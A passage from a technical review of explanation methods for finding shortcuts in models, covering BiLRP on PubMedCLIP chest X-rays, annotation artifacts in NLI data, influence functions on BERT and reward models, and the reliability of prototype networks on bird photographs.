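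Kauffmann and colleagues combined two collections of chest X-rays to imitate the start of the pandemic. One contained 2,597 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), taken before COVID-19 existed. The other was a public GitHub collection, drawn from many sources, with 342 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 193 of patients without it. DeGrave and colleagues had already shown that combining collections in this way produces shortcuts, but here the GitHub images included both classes, which made a subgroup audit possible.

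The researchers trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations and tested it on X-rays of other patients. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on patients with the disease and its accuracy on those without it.

| Test images | With COVID-19 | Without | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
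| GitHub only | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 0 | 45 | – (all correct) | 0% |

The 40% is 10 out of only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 59%. Even 23% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

A rule that labels every GitHub image as COVID-positive and every NIH image as COVID-negative would have a balanced accuracy of 82% on all the test images and 50% on the GitHub images. The classifier did better, so it was not merely recognising the source. But 45 of the 60 COVID-negative images it classified correctly came from the NIH, which a reader could not tell from the 88.6% alone.

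### Splitting a similarity score

To find out what PubMedCLIP treats as similar, the researchers used BiLRP, a method that Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It explains the inner product of two representations,

$$y(x,x')=\sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x'),$$

where $\phi_m(x)$ is the $m$-th number in the representation of image $x$. The score is high if the two images have large values in the same places.

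BiLRP first divides each number $\phi_m(x)$ among the parts of the image. It does this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network in much the same way as the prototype maps of Gautam and colleagues. The result $R_{im}$ is the share of $\phi_m(x)$ that comes from part $i$ of the first image, and $R'_{i'm}$ is the same for part $i'$ of the second. BiLRP then multiplies the shares and adds up the products:

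$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}.$$

Suppose two X-rays, A and B, each contain only some printed text and a shadow on the lung, and the representation of each X-ray has only two numbers.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the text in A | 3 | 1 |
| Share from the shadow in A | 0 | 2 |
| **Representation of A** | 3 | 3 |
| Share from the text in B | 3 | 1 |
| Share from the shadow in B | 0 | 1 |
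| **Representation of B** | 3 | 2 |

The similarity score is $3\times3+3\times2=15$. BiLRP splits it into four contributions:

- text in A with text in B: $3\times3+1\times1=10$
- text in A with shadow in B: $3\times0+1\times1=1$
- shadow in A with text in B: $0\times3+2\times1=2$
- shadow in A with shadow in B: $0\times0+2\times1=2$

These add up to 15, and two-thirds of the score comes from text that appears in both images. An ordinary heatmap of A would give the text 11 points and the shadow 4, but it would not show what either of them matched in B. If the shares come from a linear model, erasing B's text would lower the score from 15 to 3, while erasing B's shadow would lower it only to 12.

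In a deep network, the split proceeds layer by layer. Relevance passes from each pair of units $(k,k')$ to pairs $(j,j')$ in the layer below:

$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{j,j'}z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}\,R_{kk'},$$

where $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$. Keeping track of every pair would be unmanageable in a large network, but Eberle and colleagues prove that running LRP on each image separately and multiplying the results gives the same answer.

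### Right labels for the wrong reason

PubMedCLIP correctly rated pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar, but BiLRP traced the similarity mainly to text-like annotations in both images rather than to the lungs.

The classifier can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y(x,x_i)+\theta$, so if text determines the similarities, it can also determine the diagnosis. Heatmaps of the classifier were consistent with this, as evidence against COVID-19 often came from annotations in the upper right corner. Most of the COVID-negative training images came from the NIH, whose annotations were fairly uniform. The COVID-negative images in the GitHub collection had different annotations, which would explain why the classifier so often got them wrong.

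An auditor who looked only at the labels of the nearest neighbours could easily have concluded that PubMedCLIP recognises COVID-19. Suppose the model recognised only whether an X-ray came from GitHub. Every GitHub image would then have only GitHub neighbours. COVID-positive images make up 62% of the GitHub part of the training set but only 9% of the whole set. A GitHub patient's ten nearest neighbours would therefore include about six positives, whether or not the patient had COVID-19, while a random draw from the whole set would give about one. A shared diagnosis is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut here, just as a shared tag can be weak evidence for one when the class is heavily tagged.

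The real representation was less extreme but showed the same tendency. When Kauffmann and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of it, the images clustered more by source than by disease, and the COVID-positive images overlapped with the COVID-negative ones from GitHub. Such a map is useful only if someone knows the sources and colours the points by them. BiLRP needed no record of the sources, but a person still had to recognise the highlighted areas as text.

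That person might not have noticed the text in the images alone. The annotations are visible, but many X-rays have them, and neighbours with the right diagnosis give little reason to look at them closely. The study did not test this with users. It also explained selected pairs instead of complete lists of neighbours, and it describes the reliance on text as systematic without reporting how many pairs were dominated by text.

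The researchers also didn't retest the classifier with the text removed from the X-rays. The two collections probably differ in other ways too, such as sharpness, which may have caused some of the false positives. DeGrave and colleagues' text swap showed that other COVID-19 models depended on text, which makes it more plausible that this classifier did too but doesn't confirm it.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

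The same study includes a proper intervention test on everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public dataset. The researchers compared CLIP with a conventional network trained with labels and with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn without labels or captions by giving similar representations to two altered crops of the same photograph. For each model, they fitted a classifier to distinguish eight kinds of truck.

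BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched them by the trucks themselves. The researchers then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs. They also trained classifiers for 16 kinds of fish and tested them separately on photographs with and without people.

| Test photographs | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Trained with labels |
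|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 85.0% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Trucks, all with a logo | 80.5% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Fish | 86.5% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Fish with people | 83.8% | 78.6% | 75.6% | 84.2% |
| Fish without people | 82.5% | 78.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and hardly affected the other models. The type of error is even more informative. CLIP misclassified 78 of the 400 photographs with a logo, and in 43 of those cases (55.1%) it mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck. That share was below 15% for the other models. This is much stronger evidence than the X-ray pairs, because only the logo changed.

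Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by switching off the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer. A feature map records where in an image the network detects one pattern. With five maps off, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with a logo. With 20 off, it fell to 81.2% on both, so switching off that many also removed useful information.

The fish results are less clear. Photographs of coho salmon, for example, often show the person who caught the fish holding it. CLIP matched such photographs by the person's face, and SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched them by the body. Accuracy fell on the photographs with people, where the researchers had evened out the mix of fish. But it also fell on the photographs without people, and only BarlowTwins did clearly worse when people were present. The errors are better evidence of a shortcut. When SimCLR and BarlowTwins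 misclassified photographs with people, over 70% of their wrong answers were among the six kinds of fish most often pictured with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so SimCLR and BarlowTwins can match the crops without using the fish. This is sensible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

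### What BiLRP costs and where it can mislead

BiLRP runs LRP once on each image for every number in the representation. Eberle and colleagues applied it to a layer that turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into 8,192 numbers, so explaining one pair of images would take 16,384 runs. They used a random projection to reduce the layer's output to 100 numbers, which cut this to 200 runs and still gave sufficiently detailed explanations.

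The output is also huge, since two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. The researchers therefore group pixels into patches and don't draw the weakest links. This works well for a logo, but it could hide a cue that contributes a little everywhere, such as brightness or a scanner's texture.

Kauffmann and colleagues used another method to find a cue of this kind in a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector compares each photograph, pixel by pixel, with its nearest neighbours among pictures of flawless products. They split its scores by level of detail as well as by pixel, and found that it relied partly on fine noise. When they shrank the photographs with a smoother method that removed the noise, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

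The contributions add up exactly to the score only in certain networks without bias terms (constants added within the layers). The result also depends on a setting, $\gamma$, that gives extra weight to positive connections. To check the method against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two six-digit sequences. BiLRP identified the matching digits better than three simpler methods, and a small positive $\gamma$ worked best. This is encouraging, but the test network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, is far simpler than PubMedCLIP.

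A high contribution also doesn't explain why one image is a closer neighbour than another. Any two chest X-rays will share ribs and a heart, which may add the same amount to every score. To explain a ranking, an auditor should split the scores of some lower-ranked images too and look for contributions that differ. Ranking by inner product can differ from ranking by distance, because representations with large values tend to get higher inner products.

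### Explaining similarity in newer models

Several newer methods also split similarity between pairs of features. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), Moeller, Tilli and colleagues follow the gradients as each input changes from a blank reference to its actual content. The method works for two images as well as for an image and a caption. They warn that it gives an approximation and does not reliably predict what would happen if a feature were absent. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that this approach is closely related mathematically to BiLRP, which Vasileiou and Eberle applied to text in 2024.

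Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, instead hide random parts of the image and caption and fit a formula to the resulting similarity scores. In one example, CLIP matched the word "doll" in the caption to an image patch showing the word "dollar". The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the researchers used about two million masked combinations per explanation. The method also became less accurate as the number of image patches grew. Scale can cause worse problems for other methods. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that MaskCLIP, an older technique, gave uninterpretable results on a model with two billion parameters.

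In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied the masking approach to another medical model and found a similar reliance on annotations. In one image, an arrow pointing to a nodule mattered more for matching the word "nodule" than the nodule itself. When they turned a liver scan upside down, its similarity to the caption fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and printed numbers now contributed most to the match. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

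All these methods explain one pair at a time, whereas an auditor usually has a whole row of neighbours. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, address this by breaking representations down into concepts that a program finds automatically. They remove one concept from each image in turn, measure how much the similarity drops, and average the result over all pairs in a group. If a row of X-rays were similar because of their text, a text concept should rank highest, provided the program had found one. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the image crops that activate it most strongly. The researchers tested the method on clothing photographs and collages of small pictures, where a simple formula based on the concept scores could account for most of the variation in similarity.

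Even a good explanation of similarity doesn't show which training examples influenced a prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes similarity from influence, for a language model that retrieves similar training texts.

When the suspected cue is already on record, counting neighbours can be simpler than explaining them. Researchers who study tissue slides use a robustness index for this, which *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) defines as

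$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type from a different medical centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours of a different type from the same centre. If $SO$ is 30 and $OS$ is 10, the index is 0.75. The index excludes neighbours that share both type and centre, which are the matches most likely to give false reassurance.

In an early version of this test, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image. Cancer type outweighed medical centre in only one of the models, Virchow2. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a later benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres. The index can show that a model groups slides by centre, but not whether the cause is the stain, the scanner or how the laboratory prepared the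 tissue.

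## Sentence pairs in which single words give away the label

In text, a shortcut can be a single word. Because people can read the word and programs can count it, it is easier to check what an example-based explanation seems to show. Much of this work uses natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

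### Clues that the writers left behind

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two best-known training sets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). Each worker received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label, which should be the best strategy without the premise, would give about 35%.

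To find out which words helped, the researchers calculated how strongly each word went with each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

If a word appears in 3% of contradictions but only 1% of all hypotheses, the ratio of the two is 3. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" scored highly for contradiction, presumably because adding one is a quick way to contradict a sentence. The instructions given to the hypothesis writers may have caused other habits. The sample premise in the instructions had two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was that there are animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI.

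Deleting these pairs doesn't necessarily help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would appear only in neutral and entailment pairs, and so would become a clue that the label isn't contradiction.

Other clues involve both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assume entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. The researchers built a test set, HANS, in which the rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. After training on MNLI, BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Random guessing would give about 50%, so 0% suggests that BERT was applying a rule consistently.

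A model doesn't always rely on a pattern that predicts the label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited each of ten surface patterns associated with a label in MNLI out of a sample of pairs, without changing the correct answer. The edits lowered BERT's probability for the associated label for nine of the patterns, but lowered RoBERTa's (a later variant of BERT) for only six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it had an odds ratio of 10 in the data.

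### Colour words among the neighbours

Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on 1,666 SNLI pairs and looked at the nearest neighbours of pairs that it got wrong. In one premise, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. This is an entailment, but BERT predicted a contradiction. These are its four nearest neighbours, slightly shortened:

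| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxers fight, and the one in purple tries to block a punch | Both boxers wear black pants | Contradiction |
| A woman in a purple dress and black boots drinks from a glass bottle | She drinks from a plastic bottle | Contradiction |
| A woman in purple shorts and a brown vest has a black dog beside her and another dog behind | She is walking three dogs | Contradiction |
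| A young lady in purple and black runs past an orange cone | She is walking calmly | Contradiction |

Every pair mentions at least two colours, so the researchers suspected that BERT had linked colours to contradiction. Other explanations also fit, since all four pairs describe people by their clothes and mention purple and black, neither of which appears in the query. SNLI's premises describe photographs, so colours may be common in its contradictions anyway, but Rajani and colleagues don't report how common they are. Someone who knew about the negation clue would probably have blamed the "not" in the query, although none of the neighbours contains it.

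The researchers therefore checked their guess with a heatmap method called LIME. It gave colour words some of the highest weights. This supports the guess for one pair, but it doesn't show how many other predictions depended on colours.

### A repair that introduced a new clue

The researchers then trained BERT on a larger set of 8,330 pairs made by counterfactual augmentation. In this method, people edit a sentence just enough to change the correct label. Irrelevant words stay the same in both versions, so they should become less useful as clues to the label. BERT now labelled the jumping man example correctly, and LIME no longer highlighted the colours.

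However, BERT now got another pair wrong. The pair's hypothesis was that one man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not. Before the augmentation, BERT had correctly predicted neutral, and none of the four nearest neighbours contained "not". Afterwards, it predicted contradiction, and all four nearest neighbours contained "not". Three of them were labelled contradiction. The fourth was labelled entailment, but this looks like a mistake, since people look through microscopes in its premise and don't in its hypothesis.

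LIME confirmed that "not" had the most weight in the new prediction. Rajani and colleagues also report that "not" occurs in the training data about 37% of the time before augmentation and 60% after, but they don't make clear what these are percentages of. Captions of photographs rarely contain "not", so 37% of all pairs seems too high. The figures may instead be the share of pairs with "not" that are contradictions, which would fit the argument better. Either way, the clue became stronger, perhaps because inserting "not" is an easy way to change a label.

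BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation was 10% lower with augmentation than without. This drop would be expected if the model treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. The researchers don't give the change for entailment pairs without a negation, so part of the drop might have another cause.

LIME and the count matter here because the neighbours alone could have been misleading. After augmentation, the four nearest neighbours of the jumping man also had negated hypotheses, but all four were entailments. An auditor who saw only that list might have concluded that BERT linked "not" to entailment. Together, the lists suggest that BERT grouped negated hypotheses and often separated the true ones from the false ones.

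To test whether neighbours matter to the model at all, the researchers also removed the 10% of training pairs that most often appeared as neighbours and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number of pairs at random. The neighbours were therefore unusually important to the model, but this doesn't show that colours or negations were the reason.

### Ranking training pairs by influence

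In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov looked for the word-overlap shortcut. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and ranked these by their influence on its predictions for 30 HANS pairs. In one HANS pair, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis was "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment.

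The training pairs that most supported this prediction had little to do with the active and passive voice. In one, the premise and hypothesis were the same sentence. Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In these pairs the premise and hypothesis overlapped heavily, so BERT may have reached the right answer by relying on overlap rather than grammar. This would be hard to see in an ordinary heatmap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences, not a property of any one word.

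The researchers also measured the pattern across the whole training set. For each training pair $i$, let $s_i$ be its influence on one prediction, in standard deviations, and let $o_i$ be the share of words that overlap. They fitted a curve of the form

$$o_i \approx a s_i^2 + b s_i + c.$$

If $a$ is positive, overlap tends to be higher among the pairs that most support or most oppose the prediction. The average $a$ was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for ordinary MNLI pairs. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, the squared term, whose coefficient is $a$, adds about 8 percentage points of overlap at five standard deviations for HANS, but less than 2 for MNLI. BERT therefore seemed to rely on overlap less in ordinary sentences than in those designed to expose the shortcut.

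Adding "not" to the HANS hypotheses lowered the coefficient for overlap from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and raised the one for negation from −0.0011 to 0.0003. The evidence from the same model thus depends on the query, which supports Adebayo and colleagues' advice to use queries that contain the suspected cue.

To test the method, Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that most supported each prediction and trained BERT again. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.62%, while removing random pairs changed it by 0.13%. Ranking the training pairs by influence took about ten minutes per query. They caution that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it.

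### Highlighting words inside the training examples

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, object that the overlap study already knew what to look for. They also argue that a ranked list leaves too much work to the reader, who has to guess what made each example influential. Their method, training-feature attribution, ranks the training examples and then highlights words within them. One version uses the gradient

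$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_{\text{test}}, x_i, y_i),$$

which measures how the influence of training example $i$ would change if each of its words changed slightly. Other versions rank examples by similarity, or look for words that are common among the most influential examples and rare among the least.

The researchers first tried to recover known shortcuts. Some film reviews on IMDB include a rating, such as 6/10, and a BERT model used these ratings to predict whether a review was positive. Reversing the rating changed 34% of its predictions. The better of two ordinary heatmap methods put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for 78% of test reviews. The six combined methods did so for 48% to 99%, depending on the method.

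For word overlap, they checked whether the top highlighted word appeared in both sentences of the training pair. It did in up to 81% of cases when they ranked examples by similarity, but only about 40% when they ranked them by influence. A random choice would give 17%.

Finding unknown shortcuts was harder. In a dataset of offensive tweets, the researchers read the most influential examples and noticed nothing odd. The combined method then highlighted words and punctuation such as "white" and "!". Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it and masking "!" changed 7.6%, while masking a random word changed 1.8%.

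Reading the examples did help with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When the model got a question wrong, the most influential examples often had questions of the same form, such as "Is X the same as Y?". The researchers changed "the same as" to "different from", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. They found this problem without being told where to look, and the reworded questions confirmed it. It isn't quite a spurious correlation, though, because questions of this form don't favour one answer.

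Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could find shortcuts with these explanations. They planted misleading adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and recruited nine graduate students who worked on language or machine learning. Each student did three tasks, with a different explanation method and type of planted word each time. The students saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could try their own inputs.

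| Explanation | Accuracy in naming the planted words | Average number of inputs tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Heatmap of the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

The students mostly gave up early when they had only the training reviews. Nine people are too few to give precise figures, but the gap between 3.7% and 47.0% is large. The students had an advantage over a real auditor, because the researchers had told them that the shortcut consisted of specific words. Film reviews are much longer than the sentence pairs in SNLI, which probably makes a single word harder to spot. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the same idea to photographs with a planted red square.

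### From BERT to large language models

BERT has about 110 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on a few thousand labelled pairs. Today's language models are thousands of times larger and learn from far more text, but they still make related mistakes. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "bird" when completing a sentence about an animal that cannot fly. It traces such errors to components that favour the answer that would fit without the negation, and traces their bias to the original training on general text. Having language models write the training data doesn't remove the clues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict labels from hypotheses that language models had written, without seeing the premises.

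Reading influential examples to find a shortcut only works if those examples tend to contain the cue. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with sentences containing the pattern removed. They selected test sentences that only the first model got right, so its success on them probably came from the removed sentences. A good influence ranking should put the removed sentences near the top.

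With the best method, 86% of the top ten contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few", but only 30% did for reflexive words such as "himself". For facts, where the researchers looked for sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, the share was at most 35%. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, reached 100% for reflexives but did worse than influence on most of the other tests.

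Many of the remaining examples were relevant. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself" and not "herself". But they weaken the claim that if a model uses a cue, the cue must appear in the most influential examples. An auditor could read ten such examples and miss the pattern that connects them.

The ranking method can also create patterns in the list. About 22% of the top examples for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. An auditor could easily mistake such a pattern for something the model had learned.

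One remedy is to compare two queries that differ only in the feature of interest. If $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one, the researchers rank each training example $z$ by

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

Examples that influence both sentences equally, perhaps because they share a topic, then drop out. Removing them was essential for reflexives and for words such as "any" that depend on a negation, but made little difference elsewhere. The method requires the auditor to know which feature to change.

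### Ranking examples by a behaviour

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the single test answer with a direction $v$ inside the model that stands for a behaviour, such as flattery. They argue that ranking by one answer favours training examples with similar wording, even if the auditor cares about something more general. Their score is

$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

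where $f_v$ measures how strongly the test input activates the direction.

This is as slow as ordinary influence functions, so the researchers also simplify it. They first drop the Hessian and the terms that describe how the parameters affect the model's activations. This leaves roughly $v\cdot[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$, where $a$ is the activation, $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Dropping the second term leaves $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which ranks the training examples by how strongly they activate the direction. Looking at top-activating training examples can thus be seen as a rough form of influence analysis. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

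To test the rankings, the researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then retrained it without the highest-ranked examples and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. The full method did best on all four datasets, and the simpler ones often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. This is good evidence that the rankings find examples that cause a behaviour. But someone has to choose the direction first, so the method is better suited to tracing a suspected problem than to discovering one.

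### Reward models that favour long answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs in which a person has chosen the better one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the chosen answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for the training pairs that lead a reward model to favour long or flattering answers. They took 15,000 pairs from a public dataset and switched 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In a second version, they switched 4.17% to favour the more flattering or agreeable one. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on each version and ranked the training pairs by how much they harmed the model's performance on a separate validation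 set. For the length test, this set contained 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short.

Influence distinguished the switched labels from the others with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Other scoring methods, including one based on nearest neighbours, reached about 0.6. A likely reason is that switching a label doesn't change the text, so a pair with a wrong label can look like its neighbours. Influence also did better than asking GPT-4o which answer was more helpful.

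The researchers then applied the length test to the original labels. People judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This shows that the ranking finds bad labels in real data, but not that a preference for length caused all 47.

The validation set determines what this method can find. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUC for length to 0.62. An auditor who had never thought of length would have no reason to collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Reading the most harmful examples could still help that auditor, because in the length test these examples often contained long, inaccurate answers that annotators had preferred.

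Even a known link between length and reward is hard to correct, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections weakened this link but also made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled.

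## Bird photographs and the reliability of prototype images

Researchers developed part-prototype networks on bird photographs and have tested them most closely there. The usual dataset, CUB-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with the outline of each bird and the positions of its body parts, so researchers can calculate whether a prototype's picture lies on the bird. A prototype-based audit assumes that the model responds to the patch a person sees, and the bird studies show several ways this can be wrong.

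### Compressed photographs of half the species

A prototype's picture is a good explanation only if the patches that the model treats as similar also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this on ProtoPNet with a shortcut that people can hardly see. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all photographs of those species as JPEGs, which discards fine detail and leaves faint traces. Such a difference between classes could easily arise by accident if their images came from different sources.

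The researchers built a ProtoPNet on each of three standard image networks. They tested each ProtoPNet on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the original photographs.

| Image network | Accuracy without any compression | Trained and tested with half the species compressed | Same network, tested on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
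| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Compression made the task easier, probably because the network could use it to narrow the choice to 100 species, so an ordinary test would have made the shortcut look like an improvement. Accuracy fell below 50% on the original photographs. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species whose photographs the researchers had compressed in training. Those species make up about half of the test set, so accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

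The prototypes did not reveal this. In the published examples, the network matched parts of birds to similar parts of other birds, as it should. When the researchers gave the network the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost identical. The cue was inside the patch, but a viewer would not have noticed it.

The researchers largely removed the shortcut by randomly compressing training photographs of all species. All three networks then scored between 74.6% and 77.7% on both versions of the test set. This fix takes little effort, but it requires someone to suspect compression first.

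In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added faint noise to photographs to make ProtoPNet find a prototype in the wrong place, such as matching a head prototype to a bird's stomach. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

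The compression experiment is more relevant to an audit, because real photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead a network. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are more worried about medical images, where people can't as easily tell that a match makes no sense.

### What lies outside the box

Even if a network responds to something visible, the prototype image may mark the wrong place. ProtoPNet draws a box around the highest 5% of values in its stretched grid of similarities. This assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes only the top left of the photograph.

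Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object to both parts of this assumption. As Gautam and colleagues had also noted, a cell in the final grid can depend on much of the photograph. In most networks used for prototypes, it can depend on every pixel. VGG-19 had the smallest average field of view, at about 70% of the photograph.

A cell's position in the final grid also may not match the position of its evidence in the photograph. If the network swapped the grid's rows and columns, ProtoPNet's scores would stay the same, because it keeps only the highest similarity wherever that occurs, but the box would move to a different part of the photograph. Real networks don't usually scramble positions like this, but the example shows that the box's location depends on the assumption that these positions match, not on a measurement of what the network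 used.

A cell that receives input from the whole photograph may still depend mostly on a small part of it. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) measured this by deleting the pixels that different methods marked as most important. One of these methods was Gautam and colleagues' prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). For a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the training photograph, chosen using PRP, lowered a prototype's score by over 80% on average. The original pictures were much less reliable for ProtoTree, a network that compares an image with one prototype at a time and follows a decision tree to an answer. Deleting up to 2% of the pixels according to those pictures left the scores at about 98% of their original value on average, so the pictures had mostly marked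 pixels that had little effect on the scores.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, instead altered only the pixels outside the box. For each test photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and changed those pixels in whatever way would lower the prototype's score most, within a set limit. If the box contained all the evidence, these changes would not affect the score. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two other variants, ProtoPool and TesNet.

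| Network | Shift of the box | Fall in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

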